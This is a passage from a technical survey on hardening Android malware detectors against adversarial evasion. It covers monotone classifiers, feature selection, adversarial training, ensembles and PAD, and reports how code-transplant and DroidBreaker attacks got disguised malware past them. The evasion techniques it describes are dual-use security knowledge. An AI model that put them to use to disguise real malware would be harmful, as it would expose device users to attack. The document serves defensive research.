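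If the detector in the SMS example replaces its two negative weights with zero, the malicious app still scores 1.3 after the attacker adds the game screen and the image host, or 1.6 if the game library brings in getSubscriberId(). But the harmless game now scores 1.3 too. Plain Drebin scored the game at −0.2 and classified both it and the original malware correctly. The monotone version can't do this, because the game has every feature of the malware and two more. Even after retraining, no set of non-negative weights could score the game below the malware. Lowering the bias far enough to clear the game would also clear the undisguised malware.

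EMBER's histograms don't meet the first condition. They record proportions, so adding text to a file lowers the share of every byte value that the text doesn't contain. When Gimenez and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on EMBER, the attacks got 26.5% of samples past them, slightly more than the 25% for ordinary boosted trees. On the 40 chosen features, the monotone trees withstood every attack, but their accuracy was only 76.2%.

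Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. This is true but gives a designer little help, because the processed feature could simply be the robust detector's own output.

Most of the early work was on Windows. Incer and colleagues (2018) trained monotone boosted trees on yes-or-no features of programs and lost about 13% of their detection rate, which they regarded as a trade-off for security. In the same year, Fleshman and colleagues restricted linear models and neural networks to non-negative weights, which stopped all evasion of the linear models and nearly all evasion of the neural networks. On Android, *More Is Never Less* tested monotone versions of several detectors on Hypercube. Each detector was trained on apps from 2021 and then received labels every month for 400 new apps, usually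 those it classified with the least confidence. The F1 scores cover July 2022 to December 2024 and were measured without attacks.

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin, Drebin+) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets and its unconstrained version | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

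The white-box attacker could transplant up to 100 pieces of benign code into each app. It evaded the ordinary detectors in the table at least 96.5% of the time and never evaded a monotone one. As in the Sec-SVM test, the researchers used the code's recorded effects instead of building the apps. This would weaken most claims of robustness, but it doesn't weaken this one because the guarantee covers every possible addition, including those no real app could contain.

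The neural network lost the most because the constraint has to apply to every layer. When the researchers constrained only the output layer, F1 still fell by 20 points and the attacker evaded the network every time, because added features could reduce the signals that reached that layer.

MalSets, the new detector in the study, needs the constraint only in its final step. A general text encoder turns each string from the app into a list of numbers, and a small network converts these into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value that any string in the app produces, then adds up these maximums with non-negative weights. If SEND_SMS gives 0.9 in one position and a popular image host gives 0.2, the result is 0.9 with or without the image host. The small network needs no constraint because adding strings can never lower a maximum. MalSets can also use strings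 that first appear after training, which make up 85% of the distinct strings in Hypercube's test period.

MalSets had a higher F1 score than the ordinary Drebin and a slightly higher one than the ordinary neural network, so a monotone detector is not necessarily weak. But it scored almost ten points lower than its own unconstrained version, which is the fairer comparison.

A monotone detector's guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or hide features. Suppose a second harmless game is like the first but does not start when the phone does. With the two negative weights at zero, it scores 0.8, so the detector has to lower its bias from −1.0 to −1.9 to let it pass. The SMS malware then scores only 0.4. An attacker who hides the call to sendTextMessage() removes 0.4 for the call and 0.3 for the used permission, which brings the score to −0.3. The same change would not have evaded plain Drebin,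 where the score would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.6. *More Is Never Less* leaves such attacks out of its tests and calls removing malicious features without breaking the app an open problem. The guarantee therefore does not cover DroidBreaker, which hides features as well as adding them.

A partial remedy is to merge features that an attacker can swap for one another. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of replacing the Windows call CreateFile with its equivalent, CreateFileEx, which changes the count of each call but not their total. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone network. It withstood 96% of the attacks on EMBER features, compared with 82% for the ordinary network, and was slightly more accurate. It guarantees robustness only if training covers every kind of change the attacker can make. A related feature set for Android,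 APIGraph, groups API calls with similar functions, but McFadden and colleagues describe its purpose as coping with software that changes over time.

### Leaving out features that are cheap to change

A detector that forbids negative weights ignores every feature that indicates a benign app, however hard that feature is to add. SecureDroid, which Chen, Hou and Ye published in 2017, instead evaluates each feature by how much it contributes to the classification and how hard it is for an attacker to manipulate. Its selection procedure is less likely to include features that contribute a lot and are easy to change, because they are obvious targets. Dropping useful features lowers accuracy, so SecureDroid trains several classifiers on different selections and combines their answers to try to recover it.

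Chen and colleagues tested the system on apps from the security company Comodo and reported that it resisted attacks better than the alternatives they tried. They used feature-space attacks, so the experiment assumed how difficult each feature is to manipulate instead of measuring this by editing apps. This is a serious gap because the method depends on those difficulty values. Assigning a separate difficulty to each feature also misrepresents code transplants, which add dozens of features for a single effort.

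In *Robust Android Malware Detection against Adversarial Example Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) narrow the evidence much further. Their detector, RAMDA, uses 379 permissions, intent actions and sensitive API calls selected by hand. It leaves out web addresses and the names of app components, which are easy to invent or copy and made up 6,319 of the 10,000 features in the Sec-SVM experiment. The remaining features are more closely tied to what an app can do, and malware often needs them, but most are still easy to add.

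RAMDA therefore adds a second check. It combines two neural networks that share their first layers:

- A variational autoencoder compresses the feature vector into a short code and tries to rebuild the original from it. It learns to do this well for benign apps, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the app is unusual.
- An ordinary classifier estimates the probability that the app is malware.

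RAMDA flags an app if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold or if the classifier labels the app malware, so an attacker needs one feature vector that passes both tests. Adding a few benign features may change the classifier's label, but the resulting combination can still be rare among benign apps, and its reconstruction error may then be too high. But an exact copy of the vector of a benign app that RAMDA accepts passes both tests, because it gets the same label and the same reconstruction error.

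Li and colleagues reported that RAMDA resisted attacks better than earlier hardened detectors, but these were again feature-space attacks. *More Is Never Less* later found that RAMDA was evaded least often among the detectors without a monotone guarantee, though a white-box attacker using transplanted code still succeeded 64.4% of the time. That test gave RAMDA the same 10,000 features as its rivals, so it evaluated the two networks without the 379 features.

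### Features that belong together

A feature's value as evidence can also depend on the features that appear with it. An app that sends text messages normally requests the permission, makes the API call and declares that the phone needs telephony. An app with only one of these features is unusual. Bostani, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Level Up with ML Vulnerability Identification*, learn such relations from data and call them domain constraints. Checking incoming vectors against the learned constraints detected an average of 89.6% of attack samples across various evasion attacks.

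This check detects feature-space attacks more easily, because they can produce feature combinations that no app could have. A realizable attack can't break the true constraints, because its feature vector comes from a real app. It can still break learned constraints, which describe what is usual in the training apps. Bostani and colleagues included realizable attacks in their study, mainly to test detectors they had trained on simulated attacks that obeyed the constraints.

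In *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*, Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) build the relations into the detector's features to counter spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that have nothing to do with malicious behaviour. For instance, if much of the malware in a collection comes from Chinese app markets, a detector may learn to treat signs of those markets as evidence of malice. An attacker can exploit such correlations by changing the feature without touching the malicious part of the app.

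The method replaces Drebin's individual features with groups. It first identifies primary features, those most strongly correlated with many others, and then attaches each remaining feature to the primary feature with which it has the strongest chain of correlations. The strength of that chain becomes the feature's weight wⱼ. Each group then yields one new feature, which is 1 if

σ(Σ wⱼxⱼ) > θ, where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

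and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the features in the group, and θ lies between 0.5 and 1. Since σ always rises with s, the rule amounts to requiring that the weighted sum exceed ln(θ / (1 − θ)). With θ = 0.75, that limit is about 1.1. If every feature in a group has a weight of 0.4, two of them give 0.8 and leave the group off, while three give 1.2 and switch it on. The attacker then has to add several related features to change one input to the classifier. A higher θ makes this harder but also hides more real evidence, so the authors recommend a moderate value.

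Bostani and colleagues trained the detector on 45,000 benign apps and 5,000 malware samples, then attacked it with 1,000 malware samples. They used realizable attacks, some guided by the detector's gradient and others by queries, and reported 55% better robustness than Sec-SVM in the most favourable case. Among the Android designs based on selecting or grouping features, this is the only one whose developers tested it mainly against realizable attacks.

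The grouping may give less protection against transplanted code than against single additions. A working piece of a benign app tends to bring the related features that the rule requires to switch a group on. All the weights inside a group are positive, so additions can never switch a group off, but the classifier that takes the groups as input may still treat some active groups as evidence that an app is harmless. Features that occur together also don't always serve the same function. Those of a popular advertising library occur together because many developers include the library, and an attacker can include it too.

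## The case for training on attacks and combining several networks

Sec-SVM, monotone detectors and restricted feature sets all depend on a designer deciding before training what an attacker can change. Adversarial training instead simulates attacks during training. A program alters malware samples until the detector misses them, labels the altered samples as malware and adjusts the detector to catch them. The argument for this is that ordinary training data contain hardly any malware disguised to evade that particular detector, so the detector can't learn from them what such malware looks like.

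Most detectors trained this way are neural networks, which can weigh a feature differently depending on the app's other features. For example, a neural network can treat a popular image host as a sign of harmlessness in most apps but disregard it in an app that sends text messages as soon as the phone starts. A linear model gives the host the same weight in every app.

### Retraining once

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) reports an early test of the idea on Android. The networks used all 545,333 Drebin features. The main one, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, missed about 7% of malware and flagged 3.3% of benign apps. A white-box attacker added up to 20 manifest entries to each malware vector, one at a time. The attack succeeded 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the share of malware in the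 training batches. This was a feature-space attack, although manifest entries are easy to add to a real app.

Grosse and colleagues tried to harden each network by attacking it to produce 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples, then training it a little longer with those samples included. For one network, 100 samples lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 samples raised it to as much as 79%. Elsewhere they report a 63% success rate against an unhardened network with the same layout and share of malware, so the variation between training runs may be larger than the improvement.

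Two other defenses also worked poorly. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of the original labels, cut the attack's success rate to about 40% but made the network miss considerably more malware. Removing features mostly made evasion easier, and the attack succeeded up to 99% of the time against networks that used only manifest features.

One weakness of retraining once is that the added samples reflect the old network's vulnerabilities, while the next attacker targets the new network. Grosse and colleagues suggested repeating the process with fresh attacks on each new network.

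### The min-max objective

Later work builds this repetition into the training objective:

min over θ of the average over training apps of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), malware) ]

Here f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. A(x) is the set of vectors that the attacker can reach from x. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the highest loss the attacker can cause, and applies only to malware, since honest developers have no reason to disguise their apps. The factor β sets the weight of the second term. McFadden and colleagues give a version without the first term, which minimises only the worst-case loss.

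The theorem by Xu and colleagues that supports Sec-SVM has the same structure, with an adversary who maximises the loss inside a minimisation. For a linear SVM, the inner maximum turns into a simple penalty on the weights. Neural networks have no such shortcut, so the training program has to search for the worst change again and again:

1. Draw a batch of malware and benign apps from the training set.
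2. For each malware sample, search the allowed changes for the one that raises the current network's loss most.
3. Label the altered vector as malware and add it to the batch.
4. Move the network's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on the whole batch.
5. Draw another batch and search again, this time against the updated network.

The linear detector from the SMS example gives the malware a score of 1.3, and adding the game screen and the image host lowers this to −0.2. Under the common loss for malware, log(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the score, the loss rises from 0.24 to 0.80. The search would not add getSubscriberId(), because its positive weight would raise the score. Updating the detector on the altered sample alone, with a step size of 0.1, adds about 0.055 to the bias and to the weight of each of the seven features present. The altered sample then scores about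 0.24, so the detector catches it.

But the harmless game with the same vector now scores 0.24 too, and the detector flags it. If the game is also in the training set, its loss pushes the weights back down. When the two apps count equally, total loss is lowest at a score of 0, which gives each app a 50% probability of being malware. Adversarial training can make a detector use evidence it had ignored, but only if the feature set contains that evidence.

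### Encoding the allowed changes

Grosse and colleagues listed the features that an attacker could add and capped how many could be added. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, instead gave every feature a lower and an upper bound and did not cap the number of changes. A permission that the malware already requests has both bounds set to 1, so it has to stay. A permission it lacks has bounds of 0 and 1, so the attacker can add it. An API call that the attacker could hide has a lower bound of 0 even if the malware makes the call.

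These bounds treat features as independent, but some depend on others. Li and Li allow no direct change to used permissions because these depend on other features. In the SMS example, hiding sendTextMessage() would therefore set the call's feature to 0 but leave the used permission at 1, whereas the same edit to a real app would set both to 0. Li and Li acknowledge such side effects but report that the effects barely changed their attacks in preliminary experiments, because most of the features are independent.

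Searching inside the bounds is also harder than with images, because the gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change, but a feature can only jump from 0 to 1 or back. One solution, used by Grosse and colleagues, is to flip the most promising feature, recompute the gradient and repeat. Another is to let features take values between 0 and 1 during the search, make many small steps, and round at the end. But if the search raises five features from 0 to 0.4, the loss may increase a great deal, and yet all five round back to 0 and the app is unchanged.

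The way the search measures a step also affects which features it changes. A step limited by the sum of its changes (the ℓ1 norm) changes only the feature with the steepest slope, while a step limited by its largest change (the ℓ∞ norm) moves every feature by the same amount. Against an unhardened network, one attack in Li and Li's tests changed an average of 4.5 features per app, while their ℓ∞ attack changed 2,773. Training on one kind of altered sample may therefore give a detector no examples of the other.

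### Training on a mixture of attacks

Li and Li therefore train on a mixture of attacks. For each malware sample, they run four gradient-based searches from the same starting point and keep the result with the highest loss. An attacker can use the same method and strengthen it by repeating it, starting each round from the previous result. Li and Li call this repeated version the iterative "max" attack and run it for up to five rounds.

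They also argue for letting the simulated attacker use every available kind of change at once. More options can't weaken the best attack, so a detector that withstands the best attack from the full set also withstands the best from any part of it. This is true if the search finds the best attack, which gradient methods can't guarantee for a neural network.

Li and Li used two datasets, split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. From Drebin, they had about 5,600 malware samples and the 42,333 benign apps they could still download. From AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, they took 15,467 malware samples and 91,295 benign apps from the second half of 2017. An app counted as malware if at least five VirusTotal engines flagged it and as benign if none did. The detectors used the 10,000 most frequent features. Of these, 8,619 were names of app components, which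 an attacker can add or rename.

On Drebin, training on a mixture of attacks was clearly better than training on a single attack. Under the ℓ1 attack, a network trained on the mixture detected 90% of 800 malware samples, compared with 42% and 49% for two networks that had each trained on one other attack. Under the iterative attack, it detected 65%, and the other two detected 23% and 15%. On AndroZoo, it had no clear advantage under the iterative attack, detecting 30% compared with 36% and 26% for the other two. Training on a mixture can also weaken protection against a particular attack. The network trained only on a variant of the ℓ∞ attack detected 98% of AndroZoo malware under that type of attack, while the one trained on the mixture detected 52%.

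### Averaging several networks

The second part of Li and Li's defence is a deep ensemble of five networks, each with two hidden layers of 160 units. It takes a weighted average of the networks' raw outputs and then converts the result into probabilities. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and are learned along with the networks. MCS-SVM also averaged several models, but they were linear and so reduced to a single linear model, which neural networks do not.

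Li and Li apply the min-max objective to the ensemble as a whole, using the search to find changes that deceive the average. They cite a 2018 study by Grefenstette and colleagues, which found this more robust than training networks separately on attacks and then combining them. A second version, the diversified ensemble, adds a separate training term for each member. Four members each train on samples from a different search, and the fifth trains on unaltered apps. This is meant to make the members' mistakes differ, so that averaging can cancel them out.

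But an ensemble can be worse than its best member. Suppose five networks with equal weights each output a single score, positive for malware. If four score an attacked app at +2 and one weak member scores it at −10, the average is −0.4 and the app passes as benign. Li and Li prove that if the members' errors tend to be in the same direction, the ensemble's squared error is at least the best member's divided by the number of members, or a fifth of it with five networks. The theorem sets no upper limit on the ensemble's error.

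When there was no attack, adversarially trained detectors missed less malware but raised more false alarms, and the ensembles did no better than a single network trained on the mixture.

| Detector | Drebin: missed malware | Drebin: false positive rate | Drebin: F1 | AndroZoo: missed malware | AndroZoo: false positive rate | AndroZoo: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.7% | 0.3% | 96.9 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 97.3 |
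| One network, mixture of attacks | 1.6% | 3.7% | 87.2 | 1.3% | 2.1% | 93.6 |
| Ensemble | 1.6% | 5.0% | 83.6 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 88.3 |
| Diversified ensemble | 2.0% | 3.7% | 86.9 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 89.8 |

The next table shows the share of 800 malware samples that each detector still caught under feature-space attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker tries to make each malware sample resemble 30 benign apps, one at a time, and succeeds if any of the 30 versions evades the detector.

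| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | One network, mixture of attacks | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | ℓ1 | 0% | 90.1% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Drebin | ℓ∞ | 0% | 72.4% | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Drebin | Mimicry | 10.6% | 80.4% | 83.0% | 77.8% |
| Drebin | Iterative "max" | 0% | 65.1% | 38.3% | 52.8% |
| AndroZoo | ℓ1 | 22.6% | 89.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| AndroZoo | ℓ∞ | 22.6% | 52.4% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
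| AndroZoo | Mimicry | 0% | 22.9% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| AndroZoo | Iterative "max" | 22.6% | 29.8% | 59.6% | 72.8% |

Training on attacks helped in every row of the table, but combining networks helped only in some. On AndroZoo, the ensembles did much better than the single network under three of the four attacks. On Drebin, they did much worse under the iterative attack, the strongest in the table. Ensembles usually had an advantage when the attacker planned the changes against a different detector and then tried them on the ensemble.

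Li and Li conclude that an ensemble helps when its members are already robust enough. The table only weakly supports this. A single network trained on the mixture roughly approximates a member. Under the iterative attack, the ensemble helped on AndroZoo, where that network was weak, and hurt on Drebin, where it was stronger. The diversified ensemble's members also weren't less alike under attack than the plain ensemble's. On Drebin, their outputs had an average correlation of 0.56 under mimicry and 0.39 under an iterative mixture, compared with 0.40 and 0.18 for the plain ensemble.

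The comparison is also flawed because the detectors have different false positive rates. On AndroZoo, the plain ensemble flags twice as many benign apps as the single network, so part of its advantage under attack may come from flagging more apps overall. Comparing detection rates at 1% false positives, as in the Sec-SVM experiment, would have separated this effect from robustness to the attacks.

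Li and Li also estimated which features mattered most to the diversified ensemble on Drebin. Of the top 20, 18 helped it recognise benign apps, and a screen from Google's advertising library ranked fifth. An attacker can add features like these, and eight of the 20 were among the features the strongest attack changed most often.

### What the ensemble did with rebuilt apps

Li and Li ran two tests on modified app files. In the first, a tool called AVPASS, which had no information about the detectors, disguised malware by renaming variables, encrypting strings, hiding calls and inserting junk code. On Drebin, even the ordinary network caught at least 90% of the disguised samples. On AndroZoo, when AVPASS used all four techniques, the ordinary network caught 14%, the single hardened network 48% and the plain ensemble 100%. This is the ensemble's best result, but all the percentages for that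 test correspond to whole numbers out of 29, which suggests a very small sample.

For the second test, Li and Li used an iterative attack against the diversified ensemble to modify 800 Drebin malware samples, then submitted the rebuilt apps to VirusTotal. Before the attack, about 99% of the samples set off at least 24 scanners. Afterwards, most set off fewer than 25, although none evaded every scanner. Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure were almost unaffected, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more samples. The test measures how the attack carries over to commercial products, not how well the ensemble detects rebuilt apps. It is also uncertain how much of this malware was still dangerous, because Scano and colleagues rate the share of apps that still work after the attack as low.

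### PAD and its second detector

In the tests so far, repeating an attack often defeated a detector that had withstood a single round. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, attribute this to training that never reliably found the worst attack. Their system, whose name stands for Principled Adversarial Malware Detection, adds a second network that estimates whether an app's features look artificially altered. The two networks give a joint verdict:

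- If the second network finds nothing unusual, the malware detector's verdict stands.
- If it finds the app unusual and the malware detector says malware, the verdict is malware.
- If it finds the app unusual and the malware detector says benign, the verdict is "not sure" and the app needs further analysis.

RAMDA also has a second check, but it simply flags any app that fails. PAD's second network first learns to tell ordinary apps from vectors with at least half their features, chosen at random, set to the maximum value. It and the malware detector then train together on attacked samples. In the tests against attacks, the threshold marked 5% of the validation apps as unusual.

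An attacker now has to deceive both networks, so the search maximises

J(x′) = L(x′) − λψ(x′)

where L is the malware detector's loss, ψ is the second network's suspicion score and λ sets how much suspicion counts. The design of the second network makes ψ convex, or bowl-shaped, so subtracting it adds an upside-down bowl to the loss. If the bowl is steep enough, it removes the loss's separate peaks and leaves one, which a gradient search can climb without getting stuck. In one dimension, if the loss never curves upwards by more than 2 and ψ always curves upwards by at least 1, then λ = 3 gives a total curvature of at most 2 − 3 = −1, so there is a single peak.

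PAD's guarantee concerns this search and the training that depends on it. If x* is the best attack and x′ is the one found after T steps, then

(J(x*) − J(x′)) / (J(x*) − J(x)) ≤ exp(−rT/d)

where d is the number of features and r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the curvatures. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, the right-hand side is at least exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. The theorem therefore promises only that the search will close about 1% of the gap between the original sample and the best attack, even when r has its most favourable value. A second theorem shows that training settles down, apart from an error due to the imperfect search, but it doesn't show that the resulting detector has a low loss.

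Neither theorem certifies that PAD will still detect a particular app after an attack, whereas the monotone guarantee does so for additions. The single-peak condition also may not hold everywhere, because Li and colleagues measured the curvature for 100 apps from each of two datasets and found some upward curvature in one dataset. The case for PAD therefore depends mainly on its experiments.

PAD also leaves out component names and web addresses, because attackers can easily change them. It includes the calls an attacker needs to hide other calls, so hiding one feature can reveal another. Training ignores such side effects and lets the simulated attacker change features independently. Like Pierazzi and colleagues, Li and colleagues reason that a detector that withstands every unrestricted change also withstands real edits. The same condition about coverage applies. The search must also find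 the best attack, and the theorem gives little assurance that it will.

### PAD's results

The tests used the Drebin dataset and Malscan, which has about 11,600 malware samples and as many benign apps from 2011 to 2018. Without an attack, PAD's malware detector missed less malware than an ordinary network but raised more false alarms. On Drebin, the false positive rate rose from 0.45% to 2.36% and F1 fell from 96.5% to 90.4%. On Malscan, the false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 8.6%, but F1 fell only from 97.7% to 95.8% because half the apps are malware, which limits how much false alarms lower F1. If one app in ten were malicious, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 88% for the ordinary network and about 72% for PAD.

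The "not sure" verdict did not reduce these errors much. When Li and colleagues excluded the apps that the second network rated most unusual, F1 on Drebin fell further, to 88.6% with a 5% threshold and 79.5% with 10%. They attribute this to training the second network on attacked malware, which led it to flag ordinary malware as unusual too.

An attack on PAD has to deceive both of its networks to succeed. PAD did better than the earlier defences against feature-space attackers who knew about both networks. The table shows the share of malware that each detector still caught.

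| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary network | Training on a mixture | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Iterative "max" | 0% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
| Drebin | Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 10.0% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Malscan | Iterative "max" | 0% | 47.1% | 83.5% |
| Malscan | Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 7.0% | 52.5% | 53.7% |

PAD's malware detector had slightly lower false positive rates than the network trained on the mixture on both datasets, so false alarms don't explain PAD's advantage under the iterative attack. Adding a second network is not enough on its own. When Li and colleagues attached the same kind of suspicion detector to an ordinary network and trained neither on attacks, the iterative attack evaded the pair at least 99% of the time.

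Mimicry, the exception, uses only the detector's outputs, yet it evaded PAD more often than attacks that could use the gradients of both networks. The gradient attacks therefore did not find the worst changes, and their results overstate PAD's robustness. Giving attacks ten times as much weight in training raised detection under mimicry on Drebin from 74% to 85%, but reduced F1 without an attack to 78%. The SMS example has the same trade-off, because a detector that catches malware resembling a harmless game will also flag the game.

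Li and colleagues also rebuilt nearly all the Drebin test malware and about 90% of Malscan's, using mimicry and two mixtures of attacks. PAD again held up well against the mixtures but had limited success against mimicry. Its detection was comparable to Microsoft's scanner, better than that of McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, and worse than that of Avira and ESET-NOD32. The attackers knew PAD's features but not those of the commercial scanners, which put PAD at a disadvantage in the comparison. In a sample of 100 Drebin apps, 80 passed a test with random user input before the attacks, and 65 to 68 passed it afterwards.

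### Chains instead of averages

More recent designs change either the attacks used in training or the way several detectors work together. McFadden and colleagues train on code transplanted from benign apps instead of freely edited feature vectors. *DeepTrust* (2025) keeps Drebin's features but applies several detectors in sequence. It uses adversarial training partly so that the detectors represent the same app differently internally.

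The argument for chaining detectors rather than combining them in an ensemble is that an ensemble gives the attacker one combined score to lower step by step. If the chained detectors represent apps differently, a change that gets an app past one may not get it past the next. Chaining similar detectors would add little, because an attack on the first would probably work on the others. But an attacker who knows the whole chain can look for a change that evades every detector at once, as the attackers did with PAD's two networks.

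## Does the extra effort demanded by hardened designs survive when attackers edit real apps?

An attacker has to change more features to evade Sec-SVM than to evade plain Drebin, so Demontis and colleagues concluded that Sec-SVM is harder to evade. Pierazzi and colleagues agree that more features must change, but they argue that counting them overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness, because attackers edit code and one edit can change many features. Settling the disagreement requires attacks that edit apps and a measure of effort other than the number of changed features.

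### One edit, many features

Take the app that scores +4 under a detector whose weights all lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An attacker who adds features one at a time needs at least nine of them. Suppose the attacker instead copies a working piece of code from a benign app, and this fragment brings fifteen features that the malware lacked. Twelve have a weight of −0.5 and three have a weight of +0.5. The new score is

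4 − 12 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = −0.5

and the app passes as benign after a single edit. By the measure in the Sec-SVM experiment this was an expensive attack, because it changed fifteen features. For the attacker it was one operation, which a program can carry out automatically.

An edit that changes m features lowers the score by at most m times the largest absolute weight. Sec-SVM reduces the largest weight, but m depends on how developers write their apps. The effect of a fragment also depends on the app that receives it, because features the malware already has don't count again. If the malware already had six of the twelve benign features, the score would fall only to 2.5, and the attacker would need more fragments.

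The choice of bounds matters even more. The original Sec-SVM ended up with tighter bounds on negative weights than on positive ones. With bounds of −0.1 and 0.5, the fragment with all fifteen features would add 0.3 to the score (−1.2 + 1.5), raising it to 4.3. The attacker would need cleaner fragments. Four that each add twelve new benign features and no malicious ones would lower the score to −0.8.

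Most realizable attacks on Sec-SVM have not targeted this version. Pierazzi and colleagues capped the absolute value of every weight at 0.25 (their appendix gives 0.2), and McFadden and colleagues used bounds of −0.5 and 0.5. Both choices let signs of harmlessness carry as much weight as signs of malice. Although Pierazzi and colleagues checked their implementation with Demontis and colleagues, their results may still understate how well a Sec-SVM with unequal bounds would resist an attacker who only adds code.

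### The 2020 attack on Drebin and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues tested plain Drebin and Sec-SVM on their collection of about 170,000 apps, training on two thirds and testing on the rest. The attacker was white-box and could only add code. Before the attack, a program searched benign apps for code fragments containing features with strongly negative weights, recorded which other features came with each fragment, and discarded any fragment whose features together pushed the score toward malicious. It then chose fragments for each malware sample according to how far they would lower that sample's score. To keep the apps inconspicuous, a fragment could add at most one permission, and none that Android classes as dangerous.

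A low-confidence version of the attack stopped as soon as the app's score fell below zero, while a high-confidence version continued until the app scored like a typical benign app.

| | Plain Drebin | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Test malware detected before the attack (of 5,952) | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Built without tool errors, low confidence | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Built without tool errors, high confidence | 85.0% | 73.3% |
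| Attack success rate among the apps built | 100% | 100% |

Every app that the tool managed to build evaded the detector it targeted, including Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM did force the attacker to add more features, more than 50 on average according to Pierazzi and colleagues.

The tool errors deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Pierazzi and colleagues exclude them from the success rate because they came from bugs in FlowDroid, the research software that moved the code, and don't imply a theoretical limit on the attack. That is reasonable for judging what is possible, but an attacker has to use some tool. This one failed on 19.6% of the apps aimed at Sec-SVM, compared with 10.5% of those aimed at plain Drebin, presumably because evading Sec-SVM takes more insertions, each of which can go wrong. If every error counts as a failed attack, plain Drebin still stops about 560 of the 5,952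 malware samples and Sec-SVM about 805. Sec-SVM therefore keeps a small advantage, though better software could remove it.

The extra effort might have mattered a great deal against attackers with a worse tool. Yang and colleagues published an attack in 2017 that also moved code between apps, but it tended to break them after about ten modifications. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that this attack would probably not have evaded Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues' argument that many changes are hard to make without damaging the app was therefore reasonable for the tools of 2017.

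Time was not an obstacle either. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Pierazzi and colleagues report an average of under two minutes, even against the hardened detector, and conclude that a criminal could run a service that disguises malware.

Demontis and colleagues had also expected heavy editing to leave traces. Pierazzi and colleagues looked for these by comparing statistics of the edited apps with those of benign apps. Evading Sec-SVM pushed the statistics towards the high end, but the vast majority stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps. That range is so wide that an app can fall inside it and still look unusual. The apps made to evade Sec-SVM also differed little from those made to evade plain Drebin, which is more informative because it suggests that the additional feature changes left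 few additional traces.

### Edits that change only a few features

Scano and colleagues tested the same two detectors with DroidBreaker, which makes small edits to individual components of an app. They attacked 100 detected malware samples with white-box knowledge and allowed at most 50 feature changes per app. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on Sec-SVM.

They also tried to run the 2020 attack for comparison. The original software built only four of 100 apps against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to a condition in the inserted code that the editing tool could not handle. After a small repair, the attack evaded both detectors every time, as did DroidBreaker, which made far fewer changes.

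| Average number of features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Repaired 2020 attack, as estimated before moving the code | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Repaired 2020 attack, as measured in the finished apps | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The ratios in the last column are the best available evidence on whether Sec-SVM still takes more effort to evade than plain Drebin when attackers edit real apps. Most of the 7.5-fold gap from the 2017 feature-space experiment remains with DroidBreaker's small edits, but most of it disappears with transplanted code, because even the attack on plain Drebin brings in about twenty features when one would be enough.

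The two rows for the 2020 attack differ because its software predicted only the features inside the chosen fragments. FlowDroid then imported other classes that the fragments depended on, which added more features. Scano and colleagues avoid most of this mismatch because they can predict which features each small edit will add or hide. Against a linear detector, the attacker can rank the edits by their total effect on the score, including side effects, and choose the best ones.

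Spreading the weight therefore does force an attacker to change more features, as Sec-SVM's designers argued. With precise edits, where m is close to 1, the cap on each weight works almost exactly as their theory predicts. But six changes take little work. DroidBreaker modified an average of 8.6 components per app and increased file size by 0.17%, or about 0.01 MB, compared with 913.5 components and about 24% for the repaired 2020 attack. An attacker can make one large edit that changes many features or several small edits that change few, and in these tests neither was difficult enough to protect the detector.

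Lopsided bounds would also help less against DroidBreaker than against the 2020 attack. They make adding features almost useless to an attacker but leave large positive weights on signs of malware, so an attacker who can hide those signs benefits from the large weights. DroidBreaker hides features in real apps by renaming components, encrypting web addresses and calling APIs indirectly, and Scano and colleagues report that most of the resulting apps still worked.

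### Attackers who see the score

A defence that fails against white-box attackers can still be useful against attackers who know less. Scano and colleagues also ran DroidBreaker as a black-box attack. The detectors in this test used their full feature sets instead of a selection of 10,000 features, and the attacker could make up to 300 edits to each app. The attack used its first six queries to find which kinds of component, such as permissions or API calls, most influenced the score.

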